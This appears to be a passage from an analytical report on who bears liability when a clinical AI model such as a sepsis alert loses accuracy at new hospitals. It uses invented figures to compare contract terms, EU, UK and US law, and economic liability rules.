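The hospital also needs the right to suspend the alert without penalty, because it can usually switch the software off but may still owe the fees. Suspension should be optional, because a weakened alert can still be better than none. At 45% sensitivity, the hypothetical alert flags 13 or 14 of the 30 sepsis cases each month, and some of those patients would otherwise wait longer for treatment.

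### What hospitals have been able to negotiate

Hospitals and software companies rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to know how common any of these terms are. The best-known criticism, *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009), predates the current models. It described contracts that left hospitals and clinicians liable for harm from faulty software, even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. The justification was that trained clinicians ought to notice and correct the software's mistakes. That may be reasonable for a wrong dose, which a pharmacist can see on the screen, but it is much less reasonable when a sepsis alert fails to fire, because the nurse has nothing to check.

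Mello and Guha were optimistic in 2024 about hospitals' chances of getting better terms. They called healthcare AI a buyer's market, in which many developers were competing for contracts and access to patient data. This is probably true for a large academic centre choosing between several start-ups. It is less convincing for most hospitals, which get their models from the company that supplies their record system. They can refuse a sepsis alert, but they can't credibly threaten to replace their record system over a liability cap. Small rural hospitals have even less bargaining power.

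By October 2026 the bargaining had moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies about "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". Anderson said that in most US states the provider is liable if something goes wrong while it is using an AI tool. If he is right, developers can wait, because a hospital that starts using an agent before agreeing on an indemnity with the developer bears the loss by default.

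This is one executive's account of the negotiations, and it does not include the terms either side has offered. Anderson thought, however, that more technology companies might accept some shared liability. He saw a sign of this in Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has obtained malpractice insurance.

Malpractice insurance covers claims for injuries to patients, so it would pay nothing to a hospital whose alert had dropped to 45% sensitivity but had not yet led to a claim. An insured performance guarantee would cover that drop, but the insurer would need a test for whether the model had failed, and such a test is difficult to write down.

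### A repair clause for the sepsis alert

The invented hospital might propose this clause:

> The builder must repair the model if the alert's sensitivity falls below 55% over the latest 369 confirmed cases of sepsis.

With 369 cases, the hospital can measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 points, as in its silent test. Under the clause, it can therefore tell a sound model from a badly failing one quite well, but not from a slightly worse one.

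| True sensitivity | Approximate chance of a breach at one check |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5% |
| 57% | 21% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 52% | 87% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 45% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated checks make a false breach more likely. If the hospital recalculates the figure every month during the second year, a model that is still at 60% has about a 10% chance of measuring below the limit at least once.

The clause is also slow. At 30 cases a month, the hospital would wait just over 12 months for the first result, by which time a one-year contract would have expired. Later results can come sooner because each new case replaces the oldest in a full set. If sensitivity suddenly fell from 60% to 45%, the average across the set would drop below 55% after about 123 new cases, or four months. By then the alert would have missed about 18 more patients than at 60%.

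A few disputed charts could decide the outcome. Suppose the alert caught 200 of the 369 cases, or 54.2%. The builder would avoid liability if a reviewer agreed that six of the 169 missed patients had never had sepsis. Patients without a usable score could matter even more. At Michigan, counting them as missed lowered the sensitivity of Epic's version 2 from 60% to about 42%, so the same alert could pass or fail depending only on how these patients are counted.

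Either firm could also change the model's sensitivity by moving the threshold. A hospital that raised the threshold to get fewer false alarms would lower the sensitivity and could then demand a repair. A builder could lower the threshold instead of improving the model, which would catch more cases but give the nurses far more false alarms.

Patient mix causes the most trouble. With the hospital's mix of cases, an alert that matched the builder's sensitivities of 70% and 40% would have an overall sensitivity of 50%. The builder would be in breach 97% of the time even though the model performed as it had in testing.

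A more careful draft deals with most of these objections:

> 1. Once a year, the firms review the latest 369 cases that meet the Sepsis-3 definition. A clinician whom both firms accept decides disputed cases without seeing the scores.
> 2. The number of cases the alert flagged within the agreed time must be at least 70% of the cases present on arrival plus 40% of the cases that began in hospital, minus 5% of all cases.
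> 3. A patient without a usable score counts as missed.
> 4. The alert must not flag more than 12% of encounters.
> 5. If the alert fails, the builder has 60 days from the result to repair it. The hospital may suspend the alert and its fees in the meantime.
> 6. An update does not restart the count. The builder must run the new version on the stored inputs of the earlier cases.

The builder has to calculate the 70% and 40% under the same rules, including the one about missing scores. The limit of 12% leaves some room above the 11% that the alert normally flags. Without the sixth term, a builder that updated the model every six months would never be judged, because the count would never reach 369.

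The firms can test a repair on the stored inputs at once instead of waiting another year. But the builder must not train the repaired model on the cases used to test it. If the hospital keeps half of the 369 cases for the test, it can measure the new sensitivity only to within about 7 points.

For the hospital in the running example, the new draft requires the alert to catch about 166 of 369 cases, or 45%. The alert's true sensitivity there is also 45%, so there would be about a 50% chance of a breach, whereas under the one-sentence clause a breach would have been almost certain. The change is fair to the builder, which had disclosed both figures. But it also makes a real decline in sensitivity, from 40% to 32.5%, easy to miss in cases that began in hospital. The hospital could add a separate minimum sensitivity of 34% for these cases. With about 246 of them a year, it would then detect the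 decline roughly two times in three.

Even a carefully written clause may put the builder in breach because its product worked. When nurses respond to alerts quickly enough to prevent sepsis, the measured sensitivity of the alerts falls. The contract could let the builder rebut a low measurement with an estimate of how many cases the alerts prevented, though the firms may disagree about that estimate too.

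The clause would be almost useless to a hospital with three sepsis cases a month, because it would wait ten years for its first result. Such a hospital should ask for a clause that pools cases from all the builder's small customers and requires the builder to repair the model for all of them.

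## What the law requires whatever the contract says

A contract binds only the firms that signed it. A patient harmed by a missed alert can still sue, and a regulator can still order either firm to act. Some legal rules set duties for the builder and the hospital before anyone is harmed, and others determine who pays afterwards. Hardly any mention distribution shift, so applying them to a model that fails at a new site takes some interpretation.

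### When the EU's AI Act will apply

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A sepsis alert is in the later group if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

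Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exemption covers a whole product type, so a builder that sells the first copy of an alert in July 2028 could sell the same design to another hospital in 2031, and neither the builder nor the hospital would have the Act's high-risk duties for it. A change in the patients would not end the exemption, because the design would be the same. The Act therefore exempts the products most exposed to shift, which are fixed models that keep moving to new sites as their training data ages. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but it is unclear whether that includes public hospitals.

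The amendment does not define a significant change in design. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, equates it with a "substantial modification", a term the Act uses elsewhere. If retraining counts as such a change, a builder has a reason not to repair an old model that way, since doing so would trigger all the high-risk duties.

The duties for medical devices may also be reduced. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act. Those articles include the builder's duty on accuracy but not the duties to monitor a system in use, which are in Articles 26 and 72.

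### What the builder must do

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires builders to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in both throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects this requirement to what computer scientists call robustness to data shift, and notes that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent".

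The invented sepsis alert shows why the definitions matter. When it moves to a hospital with less sepsis, its performance is consistent as measured by sensitivity and specificity, but its PPV falls from 28% to 11%. The builder must declare accuracy figures in the instructions, but the article does not specify which measures to use, so the builder could declare only the two that did not change.

Article 15 also regulates how the system is designed. A builder could argue that it complied by making the alert robust to the changes it could reasonably expect, even if accuracy later fell at one hospital. That is probably the better reading, since nobody can guarantee the same accuracy in every population. But a builder that had tested the alert at only one hospital would still struggle to show that it had complied.

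*Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the builder to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The builder also needs a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. Deployers "may" provide the data, but the article does not require a hospital to send any outcomes. A builder can solve this by making outcome data a condition of the sale. A builder that never asked for outcome data would struggle to show that it had collected data actively.

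Where relevant, the builder must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital where one firm's model scores patients' risk before surgery, and another firm's model uses that score to set its alarm threshold on the ward. The first firm recalibrates its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. But the same patient may now get a different score, so the ward alarm can get worse even though nobody has changed it. For the second firm, the change in scores is a distribution shift caused by another builder. The update probably does not count as a substantial modification, because the first firm had declared it in advance. Schnurr treats the division of responsibility as an open question.

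### What the hospital must do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The right-hand column applies the main ones to the sepsis alert.

| Duty of the deployer | Example for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Do not run an alert for adults on children |
| Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them | Send lactate in the right unit |
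| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | Run the checks that the builder specified |
| If use according to the instructions may create a risk, tell the builder and the authority, and suspend use | Switch off an alert that has become dangerous |
| Report a serious incident at once, to the builder first | Report a death linked to a missed alert |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Store the scores and their times |

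The duty on input data could cause the most argument. It makes more sense for things the hospital controls, such as units, codes and the choice of wards, than for who falls ill. A builder might say that a hospital with many chemotherapy patients had supplied unrepresentative data, but the data must be representative "in view of the intended purpose", which need not mean similar to the training data. If the builder sold the alert for all adults on wards, that purpose includes patients on chemotherapy.

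The hospital's monitoring duty depends on the builder's instructions. If they contain no checks, the hospital has little to follow. If they require a new sensitivity estimate every 369 cases, a hospital with three cases a month could comply and still have no new estimate for ten years.

Deciding whether to suspend an alert is harder than the article suggests, because switching off a weakened alert could also harm patients. The Act does not specify how large a decline makes an alert a risk. If the decline reaches that level, the hospital must suspend the alert even if the contract requires it to keep paying.

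Six months of logs would not settle many disputes. The invented hospital needs 12 months of logs to measure sensitivity to within 5 points, and six months of logs from a hospital a tenth of its size would cover only 18 cases. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which supports keeping a sepsis alert's logs much longer.

### When a hospital legally becomes the builder

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the builder's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the builder did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

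A shift in its patients cannot make a hospital the provider, because the software stays the same. But the hospital's attempt to repair the model might. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that bought software to rank job applicants. The retailer regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings screen. He considers it unclear whether either change is substantial. The same uncertainty applies to a hospital that retrains a sepsis alert every year or lowers its threshold.

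As Schnurr observes, the builder has a strategic choice before the sale about how broadly to write its original assessment, and this affects who must reassess the system later. If the assessment covers yearly recalibration and a range of thresholds, the hospital can make those changes without becoming the system's legal provider. If it covers neither, a hospital that retrains the model to suit its patients could take on that role for a system it did not design.

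The original builder would then stop being the provider of that version, but it would still have to help the new provider. Since the July amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A builder that refuses can be fined. A builder can avoid the duty by clearly ruling out any change that turns its product into a high-risk system, but this should not protect the builder of a sepsis alert that was high-risk from the start.

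### Software as a product

The AI Act provides for fines but does not compensate patients. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will govern compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products from that day under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

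The new directive expressly makes software a product. It imposes strict liability, so a patient does not have to show that the builder was careless. The builder is normally the manufacturer, but a hospital that develops a model for its own use can also be a manufacturer.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and some damage to property and data. A hospital can't use it to recover the fees it paid for an alert that stopped working. A hospital that has compensated a patient may be able to take over the patient's claim, if national law or a contract transfers the patient's rights to the hospital.

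Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use and the effect of connected products. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. A sepsis alert is arguably such a product, but one missed case would hardly prove a defect if the builder told buyers that the alert misses 40% of cases.

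A patient would have a better argument if the alert had been catching only 45%. The builder could answer that 50% was the most anyone should have expected with this hospital's mix of cases. The directive does not settle whether patients are entitled to expect the builder's average or the figure for their own hospital. Under the directive, a better version does not by itself make an older one defective, so Epic's version 2 would not prove that version 1 was defective.

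### A model that was sound when sold

Suppose a builder sells the sepsis alert in 2027 and it catches 60% of cases for two years. The mix of patients then changes, and it catches 45%. A patient whose sepsis it missed is injured and sues the builder.

The builder could argue that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. The directive generally allows this defence, but not where the cause is within the manufacturer's control and is either software or a lack of updates needed to maintain safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a builder that runs the model on its own servers, or can send new versions to its customers, cannot use the defence for such defects.

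It could still argue that the software has no defect, because only the patients changed. The patient could reply that the rule on missing updates would have little purpose if unchanged software could never become unsafe. That reply is stronger if an update would have restored the alert's accuracy than if the new patients' sepsis leaves so little trace in the inputs that no update could have helped. No court has ruled on this, because the directive does not yet cover any product.

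The builder might also use the "development risk" defence. It applies if scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of sale or while the product was in the builder's control, was not advanced enough for the defect to be discovered. The directive's exception for software and missing updates within the builder's control removes only the separate defence based on the time of sale. The text therefore does not support the claim by the law-firm blog Product Law Perspective that the exception also removes the development risk defence.

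For an ordinary shift, the development risk defence should usually fail because methods for detecting shift have existed for years. The test is whether the defect could be discovered with existing knowledge, so a builder can't rely on the defence just because it had no outcome data from the hospital. The defence would be most likely to succeed in the first weeks of an event like COVID-19.

The table shows how the directive might apply to five causes of failure.

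| Why the alert failed | Probable result for the patient's claim | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The builder sent a faulty update | The builder is liable if the update made the alert defective | Whether the update caused this patient's alert to fail |
| The patients changed gradually | The builder may be liable if it could have supplied an update | Whether unchanged software can become defective in this way |
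| The laboratory changed its units | The builder has a good defence if the instructions specified the unit | Whether safe software should have rejected the impossible values |
| A new virus spread | The builder may have a defence for the first weeks | When the failure became discoverable |
| The hospital retrained the model without the builder's consent | The hospital may count as the manufacturer | Whether use within one hospital puts the modified product "into service" |

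A builder that consents to retraining by supplying a tool for it probably remains liable for the result, because the EU directive defines a manufacturer's control to include modifications it authorises. The AI Act has no matching rule about consent. If the builder agreed to the retraining but had not covered it in its original assessment, the hospital could become the provider under the AI Act while the builder remained the liable manufacturer under the directive.

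If the builder is liable, it must compensate the patient in full even if the hospital also failed to monitor the alert. The builder can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

The contract cannot limit the builder's liability to the patient under the directive. In the earlier example, a cap left the builder paying $100,000 of a $2 million award and the hospital paying the rest. Under the directive, a family with a valid claim could recover its full compensable loss from the builder. The cap could still limit what the builder owes the hospital, because the directive only bars limits "in relation to the injured person". It does not specify whether a hospital that has paid the patient and taken over the claim gets the same protection.

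The time limits may not suit slow shifts. A patient has three years to sue from the date they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who is liable. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The ten years start again after a substantial modification, but not after a shift. If a hospital used the same model for eleven years and its patients changed in the eleventh year, the right to compensation could expire before the injury happened. It is also unclear from the directive whether a new customer's licence for an old version counts as a new product.

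### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The builder holds much of the evidence about the model, so a court must order it to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can protect trade secrets while the case proceeds. If the builder does not disclose the evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

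The duty to disclose evidence may not cover the evidence that matters most for shift. It applies to the parties to the case, and the hospital, which holds the local records of inputs and outcomes, might not be one of them. The patient would then need other national procedures to get those records.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A builder that ignored its monitoring duty under the AI Act could therefore be more likely to lose a liability case, but for medical devices that duty starts only in August 2028. The court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction too, but this is of limited use here because a missed alert looks the same as no alert being needed.

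Causation is hard to prove. At 60% sensitivity, the alert would miss 12 of the invented hospital's 30 monthly cases. At 45%, it would miss 16.5 on average. If those include the same 12 patients it would have missed at 60%, only 4.5 of the 16.5 misses are due to the decline, so the chance that the decline caused any given miss is about 27%. Sensitivity would have to fall below 20% for that chance to exceed 50%.

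The directive gives the patient some help with proof. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. But the builder can rebut every presumption, and its lawyers could use the 27% figure to do so. Better evidence would come from running the patient's stored inputs through a corrected version of the model to see whether it raised an alert. Even then, someone would have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

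### Which countries have the new law

EU states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. According to the law firm Covington, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws by 17 August, and Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules would cover apps and AI from the 9th. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

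A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its implementing law, an Austrian patient will depend on the old rules, which courts would have to interpret in line with the directive where they can.

The national laws will also differ. Covington reports that Finland's bill omits the development risk defence, while those of Germany, Denmark, Sweden and several other states keep it. A builder that failed to foresee the effect of a new virus might therefore have to pay in Finland but not in Germany.

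Each country's own law still governs claims that the hospital itself was careless. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### England's paired safety standards

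In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. The 2018 versions of both are mandatory in the NHS, and NHS England had begun reviewing them by 2025.

The builder and the hospital must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The builder considers hazards in the product, and the hospital those in its own use of it. Both must keep this work up to date after the system goes live.

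This arrangement suits distribution shift well. The builder could record that the alert catches a smaller share of the sepsis cases that begin in hospital. The hospital would then use its own mix of cases to work out the alert's overall sensitivity, here 50%, and decide whether that is acceptable. Before its laboratory replaced an analyser, the hospital would have to consider the new risk.

But the standards cover all kinds of health IT and were not designed for statistical models. They do not specify a sample size, an accuracy measure or a level of decline that requires action. A hospital could write a complete safety case without testing the alert on its own patients, if its safety officer accepted the builder's figures. The standards also do not specify who compensates a patient. A hazard log could still be important evidence in a negligence case, because it would show what each firm knew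 and when.

### What American regulators require

The FDA regulates clinical software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on it.

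A sepsis alert fits this exemption poorly, because a nurse has to act fast and often cannot see what produced the score. The FDA's 2022 guidance included among its examples of devices software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alert. The agency's January 2026 revision is more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation.

Device builders must report deaths and serious injuries to which their products may have contributed. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the builder, and such injuries to the builder. These rules work best for visible failures. If an alert's sensitivity slowly falls, each missed case may look like ordinary sepsis that was hard to spot, and nobody will file a report.

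The FDA can also approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a builder make specified changes without a new application. A plan could let the builder recalibrate a sepsis alert for each hospital, within limits and after a set test. Such a plan removes one excuse for leaving a failing model unchanged, but it doesn't oblige the builder to check whether the model is failing.

The agency has encouraged monitoring but has not made it a general duty. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that builders plan how to track a device's performance after sale. In the autumn 2025 consultation, in which hospitals and device makers blamed each other, it asked how to detect and respond to changes in performance. Neither document required builders or hospitals to test for shift at every site.

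Hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, such as a sepsis alert that uses age. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

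The duty applies to the hospital even if the builder chose the inputs. It would be relevant if a shift made the alert miss more cases among older patients, for instance, but not if the alert became equally bad for everyone. The rule does not require a hospital to validate a model on its own patients, and what counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the hospital's size and on what the builder told it.

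### What American courts have decided

Negligence and product liability are mainly matters of state law. A patient who sues a hospital for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The surveys of hospital practice could become evidence of what is reasonable. Of the hospitals in larger systems that use predictive models, 76% said they had tested all or most of those models for accuracy, so a similar hospital that had tested none would have a weak defense.

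An independent hospital could point out that only 41% of its peers had done so, but a court might still hold it liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugboat owners supplied radios. A court could similarly fault a hospital for skipping a silent test that takes four weeks. It would be harder to blame a small hospital for failing to measure sensitivity, which would take it ten years.

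The causation problem is the same as in Europe. A patient with a 27% chance of having been harmed by the decline would normally lose, because American civil courts require a probability above 50%. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery, which could help such a patient.

American courts disagree on whether software is a product for strict liability purposes. Two cases against developers show how much can depend on the facts, though neither involved distribution shift.

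In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), a family sued after a man died of a heart condition that screening with HeartWise's software had missed. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled for the developer, whose licence, as Mello and Guha describe, left medical decisions to the physicians. The ruling suggests that such a term can protect a builder from liability to a patient who never agreed to it. In the EU, the same term might affect how much safety a patient could expect, but it could not exclude the builder's liability under the directive.

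The Alabama court did not decide whether the software suited patients like the man who died, nor did it consider a case where the builder knew its model was failing at a particular site and said nothing. A licence that leaves decisions to clinicians makes less sense when an alert never appears, because a physician can only overrule a result that is on the screen.

The patient in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) suffered brain damage after surgery at a Virginia hospital. Her doctor had meant to order continuous monitoring of her oxygen level, but the order entered in Cerner's software did not start it in time. A federal appeals court revived the claim that the order screen was defectively designed. A builder can therefore face a trial even when a clinician was using the software and could have noticed the problem. But because the alleged fault was in the screen's design, the court did not have to consider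 software that works at one hospital and fails at another because the patients differ.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed either to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises or to have an independent auditor check the figure. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses.

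The state relied on consumer protection law, so it did not have to find an injured patient or prove that a particular error caused harm. This avoids the 27% problem and lets a state act before anyone dies. But a settlement sets no precedent, and this one did not establish whether the figure was wrong. It also left open whether a builder misleads a hospital by advertising a figure that was accurate at the test sites when the builder has reason to expect a worse one at that hospital.

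## Comparing proposals for dividing responsibility

Economists who study liability compare rules by how much harm each would prevent and at what cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party now often called the "least-cost avoider". That party then has a reason to compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent, and can take the ones that are worthwhile.

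Suppose 100 hospitals use the same sepsis alert and nobody knows how well it catches sepsis that begins in hospital. The builder is the least-cost avoider here because it could find out with one subgroup study for $500,000. (All dollar figures in this section are invented.) If each hospital ran its own test for $50,000, the total would be $5 million, and many would have too few cases for a clear answer.

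Suppose one hospital changes the code under which its laboratory reports lactate, and the alert stops receiving the results. No central study can catch this, because the fault is at one hospital and may begin years after the study ends. The hospital's IT staff could catch it in an afternoon by sending a few test records through the interface. Both problems can contribute to a single decline in performance, so under Calabresi's test a different firm may be responsible for each part of it.

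### When both firms need to take care

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that both the injurer and the victim can make less likely. A patient can do nothing about a faulty alert, but similar reasoning applies to two firms that must divide the cost of the patient's injury.

The table gives yearly costs for one hospital. "Harm" is the average cost of injuries from shift.

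| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Builder's study only | $5,000 | $120,000 | $125,000 |
| Hospital's test only | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Both | $55,000 | $40,000 | $95,000 |

The total is lowest when both firms act. Whether they do depends on who pays for the harm, if each firm simply minimises its own costs:

| Who pays for the harm | Builder does the study | Hospital does the test | Total |
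|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hospital | No | Yes | $170,000 |
| Always the builder | Yes | No | $125,000 |
| Always half each | Yes | No | $125,000 |
| The builder, unless the hospital skipped its test | Yes | Yes | $95,000 |
| The hospital, unless the builder skipped its study | Yes | Yes | $95,000 |

If the builder always pays for harm, the hospital has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on a test. An equal split doesn't change this, because the test prevents $80,000 of harm and the hospital would save only $40,000. The last two rules work because each attaches a condition that makes skipping a precaution cost a firm more than taking it. Lawyers would call the first a defence of contributory negligence, under which the builder escapes payment if the hospital was careless. The second imposes a duty of care on the builder.

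The result depends on a court knowing which precautions were worth taking, and these vary with the size of the hospital. At a hospital with a tenth of the patients, the $50,000 test would prevent about $8,000 of harm, so a court that treated the full test as reasonable care would be requiring a wasteful precaution.

Shavell also found that no such rule gives both parties a reason to do less of a risky activity, because a party that has met its duty pays nothing for the harm that remains. Under the last rule, a builder that has done its study can keep selling the alert to hospitals where it is unlikely to work well, because the hospital pays the remaining $40,000. If the builder pays instead, the hospital has no reason to keep the alert off wards where it performs badly.

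In principle, the firms could reach the best outcome by bargaining under any rule. If hospitals always paid for the harm, they could jointly pay the builder $500,000 for the study and gain far more than they spent. But each hospital would prefer the other 99 to pay, and most hospitals have little bargaining power over the firm that supplies their record system.

### Making the deployer answer

Bank supervision is the best-developed example of putting responsibility on the deployer. Banks use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, and many buy them from outside firms. In guidance issued in 2011, US regulators held banks responsible even for models they bought. They expected a bank to validate its own use of the model, obtain test results from the vendor, and keep comparing the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers.

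The three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 and also rescinded separate 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still covers the validation of vendor products. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it, according to ICBA's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026), a notice from a community bankers' association. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the new guidance also does not apply to generative or agentic AI. Anyone who cites banking as a precedent for hospitals is therefore citing a principle that supervisors still recommend but no longer press banks to follow.

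The argument for the principle is that the deployer chose the model, has the outcome data and can switch the model off. It also gives patients and regulators one firm to deal with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the professional user primarily responsible, though it also calls for regulators to reach further up the supply chain. Some people would go further and hold the individual clinician responsible. One speaker quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The same speaker wanted the law to force developers to disclose what their tools can do, which implies that physicians cannot carry this responsibility with only the information they can see.

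Hospitals differ from banks in two ways that weaken the comparison. Large banks can afford specialists to check their models, and regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A hospital with three sepsis cases a month is unlikely to have that kind of money. Banks also lose their own money when a credit model goes wrong, so they would have a reason to check it even without guidance, whereas the first loss from a faulty sepsis alert falls on a patient. If the hospital always pays, the builder has no reason to do its $5,000 share of the work, which is why this rule has the highest total of the five in the table.

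### Making the builder answer

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has long wanted developers to carry more of the liability. MedTech Dive reported that, under an earlier policy, the AMA said it would press for developers to be accountable, arguing that they are best placed to handle liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses. The American Hospital Association has similarly demanded that vendors answer for the "ongoing integrity" of their tools.

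At least one builder, Digital Diagnostics, agrees. It sells LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. The company's founder, Michael Abramoff, says that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its output and that Digital Diagnostics has done so for years.

A builder can also spread the cost of a claim over all its customers, and it will think harder about where it sells. These advantages help explain why the table gives this rule a lower total than making the hospital pay. But Abramoff's company has more control over its product's inputs than most builders do. The FDA first authorised the product for use with one camera model, which removes a common cause of shift. A sepsis alert uses whatever data a hospital's laboratory, nurses and record system put into it. Its builder would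 be promising to pay for the effects of coding changes it never heard about, at hospitals that no longer had a reason to prevent them.

The builder could also charge more where it expected a shift, or refuse to sell there. The hospitals most exposed to shift are small, rural or unlike the academic centres that supply most training data, so a rule meant to protect them could leave them without the product. That would be a good result for some alerts but a loss for useful ones, and the builder might not check which kind it had.

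### Each answers for what it could know and control

In October 2026 the AMA moved to a more divided scheme. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's new issue brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. Tanner describes the principle as placing accountability with whoever is best positioned to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. This is close to Calabresi's test, but adds understanding of the risks as a criterion.

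The association followed this with a policy in November. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, lists its main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.
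- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should answer for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

The AMA presents the framework as a protection for patients, though it plainly protects the association's members too. Protecting physicians is easy to defend in the case of a sepsis alert, since a physician cannot question an alert that never appears. Bettelheim gives a similar example from the AMA, in which a tool bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results and the physician cannot check the inputs.

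The demand about required tools also suits a sepsis alert. A radiologist may be free to ignore an optional program, but nurses have no such choice when a hospital switches on an alert across its wards. Under the AMA's policy, the hospital could not then blame the nurses. The policy addresses physicians' main concern, but it names hospitals and vendors in the same sentence and does not divide responsibility between them.

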